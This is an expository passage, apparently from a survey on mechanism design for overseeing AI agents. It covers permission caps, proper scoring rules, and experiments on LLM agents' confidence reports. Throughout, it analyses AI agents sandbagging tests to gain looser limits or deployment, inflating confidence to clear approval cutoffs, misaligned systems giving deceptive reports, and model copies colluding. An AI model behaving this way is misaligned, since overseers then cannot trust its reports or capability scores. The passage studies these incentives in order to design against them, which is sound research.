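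Bergemann and colleagues prove that the revelation principle holds in this setting. The honest mechanism gives each agent a plan it can carry out, with an action for each thing the agent might learn after reporting.

They then work out which policies rewards can support when the rewards depend on the agent's report and action but not on the state of the world. They find two conditions, one nested inside the other. The inner condition concerns what the agent learns after reporting. Suppose the strong agent discovers whether the fault is shallow or deep, and the company now wants a rewrite only for deep faults. Patching costs the agent nothing, while rewriting costs it 2 for a shallow fault and 6 for a deep one. Getting deep faults rewritten would take a bonus of at least 6, but the agent would then rewrite shallow ones too, so no reward for the action alone can work. In general, for any cycle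 of signals, the agent must not gain in total by taking, after each signal, the action meant for the next one. Here, swapping the two actions reduces the agent's total cost from 6 to 2, so the policy fails the condition.

The outer condition resembles Rochet's test from the last section, but it covers only cycles in which each type can pass as the next. It also accounts for double deviations by assuming that an agent that makes a false report will then choose its own best actions under the rewards attached to that report.

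Two agents of unequal ability therefore never form a cycle, because only the stronger one can pass as the other. This means that differences in ability alone don't prevent a policy from working if the designer can attach any reward to a high score. The designer can make the reward large enough that strong agents reveal their ability, and weak agents cannot score high enough to get it. Sandbagging is harder to deal with when the designer can offer only permissions.

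### A test that sets a cap

Bergemann and colleagues study such a case. For example, suppose an AI agent buys supplies for a company. The right amount to spend, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, in thousands of dollars. Only the agent sees θ. The agent wants to spend θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between what the agent spends and what that side wants. The agent's ability, *c*, is the largest order it can handle. The agent takes a test, and the company caps its spending based on the score.

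If the company knew the agent's bias *b*, it could find the best cap by comparing the benefit and harm of raising the cap slightly. A higher cap changes spending only when the agent wants to spend more than the current cap. In some of these cases the right amount is also above the cap, so the extra spending helps, and the total benefit is proportional to (1 − cap)². In the others the agent is already overspending, and the total harm is proportional to *b*². The benefit and harm are equal at a cap of 1 − *b*, so an agent with a bias of 0.3 should have a cap of 0.7. A cap above the agent's ability *c* has no effect, so the ideal cap is the smaller of *c* and 1 − *b*.

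In this model, agents face no direct penalty for underperforming on the test, and no agent prefers a tighter cap. Agents will therefore report honestly if and only if the cap never falls as the score rises.

Suppose first that ability is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1 and that more able agents are less biased, with *b* = 0.5 − 0.4*c*. The bias falls from 0.3 for the least able agent to 0.1 for the most able. The ideal cap is then the smaller of *c* and 0.5 + 0.4*c*. It equals the agent's ability up to about 0.83, then rises more slowly to 0.9. Because the cap never falls as ability rises, no agent gains by sandbagging. An agent of ability 0.85 would prefer the most able agent's looser cap, but can't earn the score needed to get it. The company does as well as if it knew every agent's ability and bias.

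Suppose that bias increases with ability, with *b* = 0.4*c* − 0.1, so that it rises from 0.1 for the least able agent to 0.3 for the most able. The ideal cap is then the smaller of *c* and 1.1 − 0.4*c*. This cap rises to about 0.79 at an ability of 0.79, then falls to 0.7 for the most able agent. Under a cap of 0.7, that agent's expected loss is 0.072. If it deliberately scores 0.79, it gets the looser cap of about 0.79 and its expected loss drops to 0.045.

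To stop this, the company must use caps that never fall as the score rises. Among the abler agents, it would like to give the most biased the least room, but that would require a cap that falls as the score rises. A cap that rose with the score would give the most biased agents the most room, so the company's best option is a flat cap.

The right level for this common cap balances benefit and harm on average across the agents it restrains, which are those with an ability above the cap:

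(1 − cap)² = the average of *b*² among agents with *c* above the cap.

With a cap of 0.75, these agents have biases between 0.2 and 0.3, and their average squared bias is about 0.063. Its square root is about 0.25, which again gives a cap of 0.75. Weaker agents can't spend that much, so the same cap can apply to everyone. The company then no longer uses the score and could skip the test.

| Rule when abler agents are more biased | Company's average loss |
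|---|---|
| No cap | 0.0396 |
| Ideal caps, with strong agents sandbagging | 0.0372 |
| One cap of 0.75 | 0.0371 |
| Ideal caps, if the company knew each agent's ability | 0.0370 |

Sandbagging does little damage here because the single cap provides about 97% of the benefit of ideal caps. The damage grows when agents differ more. Suppose half the agents have an ability of 0.9 and no bias, and the other half have an ability of 1 and a bias of 0.5. The ideal caps are 0.9 and 0.5, but the best rule that gets agents to report honestly is a common cap of about 0.65, which provides only 71% of the benefit.

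The test can also be useful over part of the range. In another example from Bergemann and colleagues, agents of medium ability are the most biased, with *b* peaking at 0.48, while the least and most able have a bias of 0.08. With ability again spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, the best rule gives all agents with abilities between about 0.57 and 0.84 the same cap, 0.57. For abilities above 0.84, the cap rises, reaching 0.92 for the most able agents, who can prove they are not in the middle.

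### Paying for high scores and catching low ones

The company could restore ideal caps by rewarding high scores. In the example where more capable agents are more biased, the most capable agent gains about 0.027 by sandbagging. A bonus of that size for a top score, with smaller bonuses for scores between 0.79 and 1, would remove the incentive to sandbag. The bonus need not cost the company money, but it works only if the agent values it, so an agent that cares only about how much it spends would still sandbag.

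The company could also try to catch agents that underperform. Ball and Kattwinkel study tests that expose a false claim only some of the time. As these tests become more accurate, a seller's best rule moves smoothly from the one it would use without verification to the one it would use with full knowledge of its buyers.

In the spending example, suppose the company lowers the cap to 0.5 for any agent it catches sandbagging. The most capable agent's loss is 0.072 if it is honest, 0.045 if it sandbags and gets away with it, and 0.171 if it is caught. A detection rate of about 22% is enough to make honesty the better choice. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) describes a possible detection method, developed by Tice and colleagues, that adds a little random noise to a model's weights. This can raise the score of a model that is sandbagging. But if a method also flags weak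 agents that are honest, they will lose permissions they should have.

### When only the motive is hidden

If all agents are fully able, a test of ability can't tell them apart, and each can claim any bias. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, as long as biases are not too large, one cap does at least as well as any menu of permissions. The best cap is

1 − √(mean bias² + variance of bias).

For example, if the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the best single cap is about 0.78. The company would rather set a cap of 0.9 for the less biased agent and 0.7 for the more biased one, but the more biased agent would then claim to be the less biased one.

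The formula also affects how a developer should train the agent. Suppose some training methods reduce average bias but make the remaining bias less predictable. Without a cap, the expected loss is the squared mean of the bias plus its variance. A cap limits the damage from the most biased agents, so the developer can tolerate more uncertainty. In one example, a developer who cannot use a cap chooses a method with a mean bias of about 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.11, while a developer using the best cap chooses one with a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.20.

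Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider an AI system with a hidden goal that is either the same as the designer's or the exact opposite. The designer keeps the final decision and can only limit what information the system gets.

For example, a hospital knows that a risky treatment would help 40% of its patients. Treating a patient who would benefit is worth 1, treating any other patient is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. Without further information, the hospital treats nobody. It then gives the AI system an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how the need for treatment differs between the groups.

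Suppose the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. An aligned system reports this, and the hospital gains 0.4 per patient. A misaligned system reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the claim agrees with the hospital's records. The hospital then treats the whole larger group, none of whom need treatment, and loses 0.6 per patient.

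A safer option is an attribute that singles out just under 20% of patients. Even if the system claims that none of them need treatment, the share of the remaining patients who need it would be just under half, which is too low for the hospital to treat them. The system can then get at most that fifth of patients treated, so the hospital gains or loses at most about 0.2. If the hospital weighs the best and worst cases by their probabilities, it should provide the 40% attribute when the chance of misalignment is below one third, the 20% attribute when it is between one third and one half, and neither when it is above one half.

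Bergemann and colleagues tighten the cap gradually as the expected squared bias rises, whereas Fudenberg and Liang's hospital switches between a few levels of trust. Their extreme types make it possible to bound the damage without knowing how biased a system is, but the bounds are pessimistic for an only slightly biased system. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers intermediate cases and finds that delegating every problem to an AI system whose values differ from the user's requires near-perfect alignment. Delegating particular kinds of problem can make sense even with moderate misalignment, if the system's better information or greater reach brings enough benefit.

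### Reports that affect later treatment

The models above involve one report and one round of action. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, extends the framework of Bergemann and colleagues to many periods. The agent's abilities and motives can change over time, and what it reports or does in one period can affect what the designer permits later. Tian also separates *capability*, what the agent can do, from *authorisation*, what the designer lets it do. The agent chooses among the actions it is both able and allowed to take.

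The revelation principle still holds, but the rule must now deter whole sequences of behaviour. An agent might understate its ability today, and perform at that lower level, to earn more freedom next month.

In one of Tian's applications, a developer tests an agent and is less likely to deploy it later if the score is high. Underperforming costs the agent half the square of the shortfall, so unlike in the spending example it is not free. The agent's best shortfall is

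δ × *B* × ω × ν.

Here δ is the weight the agent puts on the future, *B* is the value it places on deployment, ω is the chance that the developer uses the score, and ν is how much each point of score reduces the chance of deployment. If δ = 0.9, *B* = 0.5, ω = 1 and ν = 0.4, the shortfall is 0.18, so an agent of ability 0.8 scores 0.62. If the developer used the score only half the time (ω = 0.5), the agent would score 0.71.

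The test in this model measures performance perfectly, and the distortion comes entirely from how the developer uses the result. A developer that knew all four values could correct every score by adding 0.18. But if agents value deployment to different degrees that only they know, a low score may reflect either low ability or a strong wish for deployment.

The prospect of deployment can also encourage good performance. Tian considers two agents competing for one later deployment. Each agent's chance of being deployed rises with its own performance and falls with its rival's, so both put in effort even without an immediate reward.

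Tian's model also gives a reason to increase an agent's autonomy in stages. Suppose the agent privately knows how much it values control, and this value drifts over time. At the start, the designer grants less control than it would with full information, in order to reduce the agent's information rent. The agent's initial information gradually becomes less relevant, so the designer withholds less control over time. If each period's value carries over half of the last, the amount withheld halves each period. Total autonomy need not rise steadily, because the agent's value of control can also fall and the designer may be unable to offer strong enough incentives for the agent to use its freedom well.

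### Assumptions behind the cap

The cap model treats ability and bias as a single dimension, so knowing an agent's ability is enough to know its bias. In practice, two equally able agents may have different biases, and a test of ability cannot tell them apart. If the company can set caps only by score, it has to use the average squared bias at each level of ability. The test is still useful if that average falls as ability rises.

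When abler agents are more biased, the company must also be able to keep its promise of a 0.75 cap whatever the score. If an agent reveals that it is fully able, the company will want to lower that agent's cap to 0.7, which gives the agent a reason to sandbag. The company can avoid this ratchet effect by not running the test. When abler agents are less biased, the company needs no such promise, because it already prefers the cap that follows an honest score.

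Tian also assumes that the designer can commit to a rule for the whole relationship, and leaves limited commitment to later work. This assumption is stronger over many periods than over one, since each report gives the designer new reasons to change the rule.

Some of the AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned in the last section require stricter safeguards for more capable models, which gives models a reason to sandbag. But the advice to use a single cap doesn't directly apply here, because in the cap model ability does harm only through the agent's own bias, while these frameworks also guard against abilities that would be dangerous no matter who used them.

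An agent must also recognise a test to sandbag only there. If it can't tell tests from real work, it has to underperform in both and may lose what it hoped to gain. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that designers could exploit this uncertainty, but also cite evidence that leading models can already tell tests from real work at rates well above chance.

The most demanding assumption is that the company knows how bias changes with ability. Suppose it believes that more able agents are less biased when they are more biased. It will use caps that rise to 0.9, and every agent will take the test honestly, so the scores will be accurate. But the most able agent will have a cap of 0.9 instead of 0.7. The company couldn't detect the mistake from the scores, because they measure only ability.

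If the company thinks the two patterns are equally likely, the average squared bias is almost the same at every ability level, and the best rule is a single cap of about 0.79. The test then doesn't help, even though agents would have no reason to cheat on it. To do better, the company needs evidence about bias itself, for example by comparing what agents spent with what their tasks turned out to need.

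## Reports that can be checked against outcomes

Unlike many other reports, an agent's stated chance of success is one the designer can compare with a result once the agent has attempted the task. A single result is weak evidence about whether the report was accurate, because an agent with a 0.7 chance of success will often succeed and an agent with a 0.9 chance will sometimes fail. But the designer can base the reward on both the report and the result, so that the agent expects the highest reward when it states the chance it believes it has.

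### Proper scoring rules

A *scoring rule* pays an agent *S*(*r*, *y*), where *r* is the probability it stated and *y* is the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The rule is *proper* if stating its true belief gives the agent the highest expected score, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives a lower one. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. One version is

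*S*(*r*, *y*) = 1 − (*r* − *y*)².

An agent that believes its chance of success is *p* expects to receive 1 − (1 − *r*)² with probability *p* and 1 − *r*² with probability 1 − *p*. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives an expected score of

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when *r* = *p* and negative otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. An agent that believes the probability is 0.7 expects a score of 0.79 if it reports 0.7 and 0.78 if it reports 0.8.

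Some rules that give higher rewards for closer forecasts are not proper. If the reward were 1 − |*r* − *y*|, the same agent would expect a reward of 0.58 if it stated 0.7 and a reward of 0.7 if it stated 1, so it would exaggerate.

Under the Brier score, an honest agent's expected score, plotted against its belief, is a U-shaped curve. The expected score from always stating 0.8 is a straight line that touches the curve at 0.8 and lies below it everywhere else. An agent with any other belief therefore expects a lower score from stating 0.8 than from being honest. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) reviews the general result that every proper rule comes from a convex curve in this way. The logarithmic score, another common proper rule, is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what actually happened.

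### A prize for crossing the cutoff

Suppose the coordinator in the running example rewards every agent with a Brier score and continues to give the task to any agent that states at least 0.8. An agent that believes 0.7 loses 0.01 in expected score by stating 0.8 but gains 0.05 from getting the task, so it will still misreport.

The coordinator could give the score more weight. Zhou and colleagues state the general condition: if getting selected is worth *b*, the score has weight η and the agent is *d* below the cutoff, misreporting pays whenever

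*b* > η*d*².

For the agent at 0.7, any weight above 5 makes honesty the better choice. An agent at 0.79 loses only 0.0001 by stating 0.8, so the weight would have to exceed 500. However large the weight, misreporting still benefits agents close enough to the cutoff, because stating the cutoff earns the full prize and the penalty for a small exaggeration is close to zero. The logarithmic score has the same weakness, and for the agent at 0.79 its weight would have to exceed 160.

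Scoring still helps. With a weight of 1, agents that believe less than about 0.58 report honestly, because reporting high enough to reach the cutoff would lower their expected score by more than 0.05. If agents' beliefs are evenly spread between 0 and 1, those that get the task have a 0.79 chance of success on average. That average would be 0.9 if all agents were honest and 0.5 without scoring.

Perhaps the sudden jump is the problem, and the coordinator should make approval rise smoothly. Suppose an agent that states *r* gets the task with probability *r*. Let *w*_A be the value of the task to the agent and *w*_C the weight on its score. The agent then chooses *r* to maximise

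*w*_A *r* − *w*_C (*r* − *p*)².

The derivative is *w*_A − 2*w*_C(*r* − *p*), which is zero when

*r* = *p* + *w*_A/(2*w*_C).

Every agent overstates its chance of success by *w*_A/(2*w*_C), or 0.025 in the example, unless that would push its report above 1. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, derive this formula and extend it to other smooth approval rules, where the inflation is proportional to how steeply approval rises. The coordinator can subtract 0.025 from each report to recover the agents' beliefs. But it has given up most of its ability to choose between strong and weak agents, since an agent with a 0.3 chance of success now gets the task about a third of the time.

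A better option is to keep the sharp cutoff and raise it. With a score weight of 2, an agent that believes 0.8 would lose 0.05 by stating 0.958. If the coordinator sets its cutoff at 0.958, agents that believe at least 0.8 will state that or more, and agents with lower beliefs would lose more by exaggerating that far than they would gain from approval. The coordinator therefore selects the agents it wants, even though many of them misreport. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* calls such a cutoff the *reserve* and proves that it works for every strictly proper score, whatever the distribution of beliefs. The chance of approval can also rise gradually towards the reserve, as long as it can rise by about 0.13 for each 0.01 of stated probability.

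The method fails if the prize is too large relative to the score. With a weight of 1, an agent at 0.8 loses only 0.04 by stating 1, so no cutoff is high enough. The coordinator must also know what the task is worth to the agents. If some value it at 0.05 and others at 0.01, a single cutoff cannot sort both groups correctly, as with the earlier applicants who differed in how far they could inflate their scores.

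### Taking back the prize

Boutilier's *compensation rule* cancels an expert's stake in the decision that the forecast informs. In his example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain, then holds a ceremony in the park if the chance is low and in a banquet hall if it is high. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gains if the mayor books the hall. Under the rule, the mayor pays a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision, so the forecaster is left with only the score. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal for such an expert has this form.

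The coordinator would therefore reward each agent with its Brier score and deduct 0.05 from any agent that gets the task. The agents don't need to know the cutoff, because the coordinator can promise to deduct whatever benefit an agent gets from the decision.

The agents must also be willing to take part. An agent that expects to get the task without reporting will report only if its total payoff from doing so is at least 0.05. The version of the Brier score used here gives an honest agent at least 0.75, which is more than enough, but a designer paying real money would want to offer less. Boutilier advises consulting experts who must answer, or whose interests are either close to the designer's or small in comparison.

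The more serious requirement is that the designer know the expert's benefit. If the coordinator deducts 0.05 but the task is worth 0.06, the remaining 0.01 leads agents less than 0.1 below the cutoff to overstate their chances. If the task is worth only 0.04, getting it leaves the agent 0.01 worse off, and agents that put their chances between 0.8 and 0.9 will report slightly less than 0.8 to avoid it.

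Such mistakes do limited damage, because the misreports that change a decision come from agents near the cutoff, where the designer is almost indifferent. In the example, each wrong decision loses the designer at most 0.1. Boutilier suggests a score that penalises errors more heavily around the cutoffs that matter most.

Compensation makes the reports honest, but it may not improve the decisions. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* shows that when a high enough cutoff exists, selection with compensation is no better than selection with that cutoff. Compensation is still useful if the coordinator needs the probabilities for something else, such as deciding how many backup agents to assign.

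### Outcomes that depend on the decision

These calculations assume that the coordinator scores every agent, including those that don't get the task. Usually it can't, because an agent that never attempts the task produces no result. If the coordinator scores only the agents it selects, even the constant in the Brier score affects what agents report. Under 1 − (*r* − *y*)², an agent with no chance of success would gain 0.36 from the score by stating 0.8, on top of the 0.05 from the task. Without the constant, the score is −(*r* − *y*)², which is never positive. An agent that believes its chance is 0.9 would then expect to lose 0.09 from the score and gain 0.05 from the task, so it would understate its chance to avoid selection.

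Othman and Sandholm showed in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) that this can corrupt advice even from an expert with no stake in the decision. Suppose an expert knows that plan A has a 0.5 chance of success and plan B a 0.1 chance. The designer carries out whichever plan the expert rates higher and rewards the expert with a Brier score for its forecast about that plan. An honest expert gets plan A chosen and expects a score of 0.75. If the expert instead rates plan A at 0.05 and plan B truthfully at 0.1, the designer carries out plan B, so the false forecast about plan A is never tested and the expert expects a score of 0.91.

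Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule solves this problem when the designer always takes the action with the highest stated chance of success. A symmetric rule treats success and failure alike, as the Brier score does. They also found asymmetric rules that work for a single expert. For example, adding a bonus of 1 for success to the Brier score gives an honest expert an expected payoff of 1 + *p*², where *p* is the chosen plan's chance of success. The expert then wants the designer to choose the better plan, since it expects 1.25 from plan A and 1.01 from plan B. But they found that in a market where several experts trade in turn, an expert can always benefit from exaggerating.

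Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied such *decision scoring rules* more generally in 2020. According to Lovén and colleagues, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that when the designer bases the decision on the report, the designer can elicit a truthful report only of the recommended action's expected value. The expert has no reason to be accurate about the alternatives. That is enough for a designer who only wants to know what to do, but not for one who wants to know how close the choice was. The designer must also be able to measure the value of the result.

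To get honest forecasts about every action, the designer can randomise. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) writes the expert's expected score as

∑ *D*ᵢ(*Q*) × *P*ᵢₒ × *S*ᵢₒ(*Q*),

summed over actions *i* and outcomes *o*. Here *Q* is the expert's report, *P*ᵢₒ is its belief about how likely outcome *o* is after action *i*, and *D*ᵢ(*Q*) is the probability that the designer takes action *i* after seeing the report. The report affects both the score and the choice of action. In 2014, Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and two co-authors showed that the designer can remove the second effect by dividing each score by *D*ᵢ(*Q*), so that the two cancel. This works only if every action has some chance of being taken.

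In the example, the designer might take the higher-rated plan 90% of the time and the other 10%. An honest expert's expected payment is then 0.75 + 0.91, whichever plan the designer favours, so the expert gains nothing by steering the choice. But taking the worse plan one time in ten lowers the average chance of success by 0.04, and the designer has to multiply the score by ten when it does so. Choosing the worse plan only 1% of the time would reduce the loss to 0.004 but raise the multiplier to 100. The designer must also carry out a plan it expects to fail whenever chance selects it, which may be unacceptable for a medical treatment or a change to a live database.

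*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids randomisation by using at least two experts and rewarding each for doing better than the others. Their scores sum to zero, so they cannot all gain by steering the designer towards a predictable action. This restores good incentives while letting the designer always take its preferred action. The method doesn't remove outside interests that the experts share, such as the value each agent in the running example places on the task.

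Some outcomes don't depend on the decision. Where the mayor holds the ceremony doesn't affect whether it rains, so the mayor can score the forecast either way. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) uses this to score recommendations directly. The adviser's reward is what its recommended action would have been worth to the designer given the outcome, whether or not the designer followed the advice. When the decision does affect the outcome, another possible fix is to score the report against a related quantity or one that is settled before the decision.

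### Helpfulness, calibration and autonomy

Lovén and colleagues apply this theory to AI agents that are allowed to act without human approval when their stated confidence is high enough. They call an agent fully *helpful* if it always chooses the action with the highest task reward, fully *calibrated* if it always states its true chance of success, and fully *autonomous* if its actions never need human approval.

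They prove that no agent can have all three properties if, on some tasks, the most helpful action's chance of success is below the approval cutoff. Suppose the best repair for a program has a 0.7 chance of working and the cutoff is 0.8. An agent that proposes this repair and honestly states 0.7 won't be approved. It can get approval by stating 0.8, which gives up calibration, or by proposing a smaller repair that is more likely to work, which gives up helpfulness. With a sharp cutoff, an agent can have any two of the properties as long as each task has a safe enough alternative.

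This part of the argument requires no theory of incentives, and the loss of full autonomy isn't necessarily bad. An overseer who sets a cutoff of 0.8 wants to stop actions with a 0.7 chance of success. But the overseer's best rule gives an agent rewarded for autonomy a reason to inflate its reported confidence. Lovén and colleagues prove that, under the Brier score, a linear approval rule cannot perfectly separate good actions from bad ones, but a raised cutoff can if the score has enough weight.

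Calibration here must hold for each task. Many audits check only whether an agent succeeds 80% of the time when it states 0.8, and an agent can pass such an audit while withholding information. Suppose half of its tasks have a 0.95 chance of success and the other half 0.7. If it states 0.825 every time, its stated confidence matches its average success rate, but every action clears a cutoff of 0.8 and the overseer can't tell from the reports which tasks are riskier.

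Training can also inflate an agent's reports without strategic reasoning. Suppose the reports vary randomly and symmetrically around the agent's belief. The Brier score penalizes errors in either direction equally, but higher reports win approval more often. Lovén and colleagues prove that a standard kind of reinforcement learning then pushes the average report above the belief. If approval requires reaching a sharp cutoff, an honest agent that tries only slightly different reports may never reach it, and so may stay honest.

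The experiment tested selection rather than training. The researchers took 100 arithmetic, factual and coding tasks and sampled up to 32 answers to each from Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. They measured confidence as the average probability that the model assigned to the words in its answer. A program then gave each answer a Brier score, added a bonus if the confidence reached a cutoff, and selected the answer with the best total. Six sample sizes, six bonus sizes, three cutoffs and five random seeds gave 540 configurations.

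With 32 answers to choose from, the largest bonus increased the squared error of the selected confidences by 41% compared with no bonus. On tasks where the model's true success rate was below a cutoff of 0.7, 65.8% of the selected confidences were between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 18.6% without selection. With no bonus, selection halved the squared error. All five of Lovén and colleagues' predictions held, both for this model and for two other small models, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B.

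These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because three of the five predictions follow from the selection rule. With no bonus, the program picks the answer with the smallest squared error, so adding a bonus cannot reduce that error, and choosing from 32 answers cannot do worse than taking the first. A larger bonus can only move the choice from a confidence below the cutoff to one above it. The fourth prediction, that inflation is greater on tasks below the cutoff, also held when the program picked answers at random, because the models were already overconfident on hard tasks. The fifth, that confidences bunch just above the cutoff, failed at two of the three cutoffs under an alternative way of selecting answers. The models never learned about the bonus, so the experiment shows what selection does to a pool of answers but not whether a model would inflate its confidence to win approval.

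Lovén and colleagues propose two solutions that give up some autonomy to preserve helpfulness and calibration. In one, *commitment*, the overseer decides in advance which tasks the agent may handle alone, and the agent passes the others to a trusted person or a more capable system. This requires a competent substitute and a way to enforce honest reports, because the agent still has a reason to inflate them.

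The other is *role separation*, where one model chooses the action and a second estimates its chance of success. The second model is rewarded only for accuracy, so it has no incentive to inflate the estimate. But it needs all the relevant information the first model has, and the coordinator's problem arose because only the agent has some of that information. Even small errors matter because the share of risky actions wrongly allowed grows in proportion to the errors in the second model's estimates.

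The theory covers one overseer and one decision at a time, and assumes the agent knows its exact chance of success. The theorem rules out only meeting all three properties perfectly, so an agent could still come close if few of its tasks fall below the cutoff.

### An audited rule for language-model agents

Zhou and colleagues tested payment rules on language-model agents. In their main setting, six agents each find documents for a web query and state the probability that their documents are relevant. The coordinator passes on the results of the two highest-ranked agents. Because the documents already exist when the agents report, the coordinator can check the documents of agents it didn't select.

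Under their rule, the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism, each agent receives

−*G* − *P* + (*z*/ε) × [*xy* + η*S*(*r*, *y*)].

*G* is the benefit the agent gets from being selected, which the rule takes back, as Boutilier proposed. *P* is the *pivot charge*, the amount by which this agent's presence reduces the other agents' total reported value. It works like the payments in the shared-server example, where each team paid for the loss its request caused the others.

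The terms in brackets depend on the outcome. The coordinator audits each agent with probability ε, and *z* is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. Dividing by ε makes the average payment the same as if the coordinator audited every agent. The term *xy* is a credit for success, where *x* is the value of the agent's position and is zero for agents that aren't selected. *S* is the Brier score, and η is its weight.

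Suppose one position is worth 1 and a rival states 0.75. An agent that believes 0.7 could win by stating 0.8. It would expect a credit of 0.7 and a charge of 0.75, so it would lose 0.05, plus another 0.01 through the Brier score. An agent that believes 0.8 would gain 0.05 by winning. The credit and the charge therefore lead agents to compete only when they are better than the rival they displace. These two terms alone would leave an agent indifferent among all reports that produce the same selection. In one of Zhou and colleagues' cases, any report from 0.01 to 0.36 was equally good for the agent under them. Adding the Brier score makes the agent's actual belief, 0.165, the single best report.

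An honest report is then each agent's only best choice, whatever the others report. The same holds for a simpler rule that uses only the deduction and the Brier score. Zhou and colleagues call this rule Compensated Proper Scoring and credit it to Boutilier.

The tests of the rules used 200 queries and a mix of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro models. In the first experiment, described earlier, rewarding selection alone raised stated confidence by 0.218 compared with a neutral repeat of the question. Adding a Brier score reduced the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% of the agents below the cutoff still crossed it.

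In a second experiment, each agent could use a calculator that listed its expected payoff from every permitted report. The calculator did not mark the best report, and the agent still chose what to report.

| Payoff rule | Calculator? | Agents crossing the cutoff | Average distance between report and initial belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral repeat | No | 0% | 0.185 |
| Selection only | No | 95.8% | 0.387 |
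| Selection plus Brier score | No | 51.6% | 0.225 |
| Selection plus Brier score | Yes | 75.3% | 0.325 |
| Compensated Proper Scoring | Yes | 2.1% | 0.007 |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | Yes | 0.8% | 0.014 |

The Brier score was unlikely to keep agents honest here. Being selected was worth 1, the same as the largest possible penalty, so agents almost always gained by crossing the cutoff. More agents crossed it when they had the calculator, perhaps because it made this gain clearer. A smaller reward for selection or a more heavily weighted score should work better, though agents near the cutoff would still misreport.

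The low figures for the two compensated rules show that the agents could find the honest report in a table where it had the highest payoff. Zhou and colleagues did not test these rules without the calculator, so the results don't show whether agents would work out from a description of the rule alone that the honest report had the highest payoff. The simpler rule did better than Audited Pivot Scoring on one measure, reproducing the selection that honest reports would have given in 92.5% of queries, against 85.5%.

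Zhou and colleagues also replaced the models' final choice with a program that picked the most profitable report. On the web queries, Audited Pivot Scoring then reproduced the honest selection 99.2% of the time, while the plain Brier score never did. In a second setting, six specialist agents diagnosed 50 database faults, and two of the agents could have their diagnosis escalated. The success rate rose from 62.7% under the Brier score to 90.7% under the audited rule. These figures show that the rule works as designed when agents always pick the most profitable report, but they don't measure how language models respond to it.

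When agents first discussed their estimates with one another, the squared error of their beliefs fell by half, but a quality score for the selected documents fell from 0.453 to 0.364. This happened because the beliefs had become more accurate on average but less useful for ranking the agents. Strategic reporting under the plain Brier score still reduced the quality score further, to 0.301.

The pivot charge is useful when agents make mistakes. Near a cutoff, the Brier penalty for a small misreport is tiny, but the charge and the success credit add a loss proportional to the gap between the agent and its rival. When Zhou and colleagues added random errors to the program's payoff calculations, the selection changed in 18.6% of cases under the simpler rule and 11.2% under the audited rule. The simpler rule came close to the audited rule's result only when the Brier score had about eight times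 the weight, which multiplies the audit-related variance of that payment by 64.

Auditing less often takes less work but makes payments more erratic. If the coordinator audits one agent in ten, it has to multiply each audited payment by ten to keep the average incentive the same. Compared with full auditing, this made the variance of payments 15 times as high on the web queries and 30 times as high on the database faults. In just over half of the rounds, the coordinator audited nobody. Only an agent that maximizes its average payment will respond as it would under full auditing. The choice of whom to audit must also be independent of the reports. In the running example, auditing an agent that didn't get the task would mean letting it attempt the task anyway.

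The rule is less reliable when the coordinator misjudges the benefit of selection. With an error of 5%, the program reproduced the honest selection in 46.5% of cases under the audited rule and about 15% under the simpler one, compared with 100% under both when the estimate was exact. Suppose selection is worth 1.05, the coordinator deducts 1, and there is a single position worth 1. The remaining 0.05 gives an agent a reason to overstate its chance if that chance is within 0.22 of the cutoff under the simpler rule, or within 0.05 under the audited rule. Zhou and colleagues prove that no finite weight on the score removes this incentive entirely.

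An exact estimate of the benefit is realistic if the benefit is a credit that the coordinator hands out. It is much less realistic if the agent values influence over later decisions, or if training has given the agent an unmeasured preference for being chosen.

The guarantee also does not cover collusion. Suppose two agents with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.75 compete for one position. If the second reports 0.25 instead of 0.75, it loses 0.25 through the Brier score, but the first agent's charge falls by 0.5. Two copies of the same model that cared about their combined payoff would therefore gain 0.25 from the lie.

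## Reports that can only be checked against other reports

The reward rules in the last section all require the designer to observe an outcome. A designer who asks whether an essay is well argued, or whether a summary of fifty papers is fair, may never observe one. The designer can still use *peer prediction*, which means asking a second agent the same question and rewarding each agent according to how well its report predicts the other's. This relies on both agents looking at the same thing, so that what one sees is evidence about what the other sees.

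### Treating a report as a prediction

The simplest rule pays agents for agreeing with each other, but it fails when one answer is much more common than the other. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) gives an example in which a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A buyer has a good experience with probability 0.85 if the quality is high and 0.45 if it is low. Even after a bad experience, a buyer should expect the next buyer to have a good one with probability 0.54, so a buyer paid for agreement will report a good experience.

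Miller and colleagues instead treat the report as a prediction. The designer calculates how likely another buyer is to report "good" given the first buyer's experience. The probability is 0.71 if that experience was good and 0.54 if it was bad. The designer then uses a proper scoring rule to score the probability implied by the first buyer's report against the other buyer's actual report. Under the logarithmic score, a buyer with a bad experience expects a score of −0.69 from reporting it and −0.75 from hiding it. If the other buyer is honest, an honest report has the highest expected score because only that report implies the buyer's true expectation. Buyers don't have to calculate any probabilities, but they have to trust that the designer has done so correctly.

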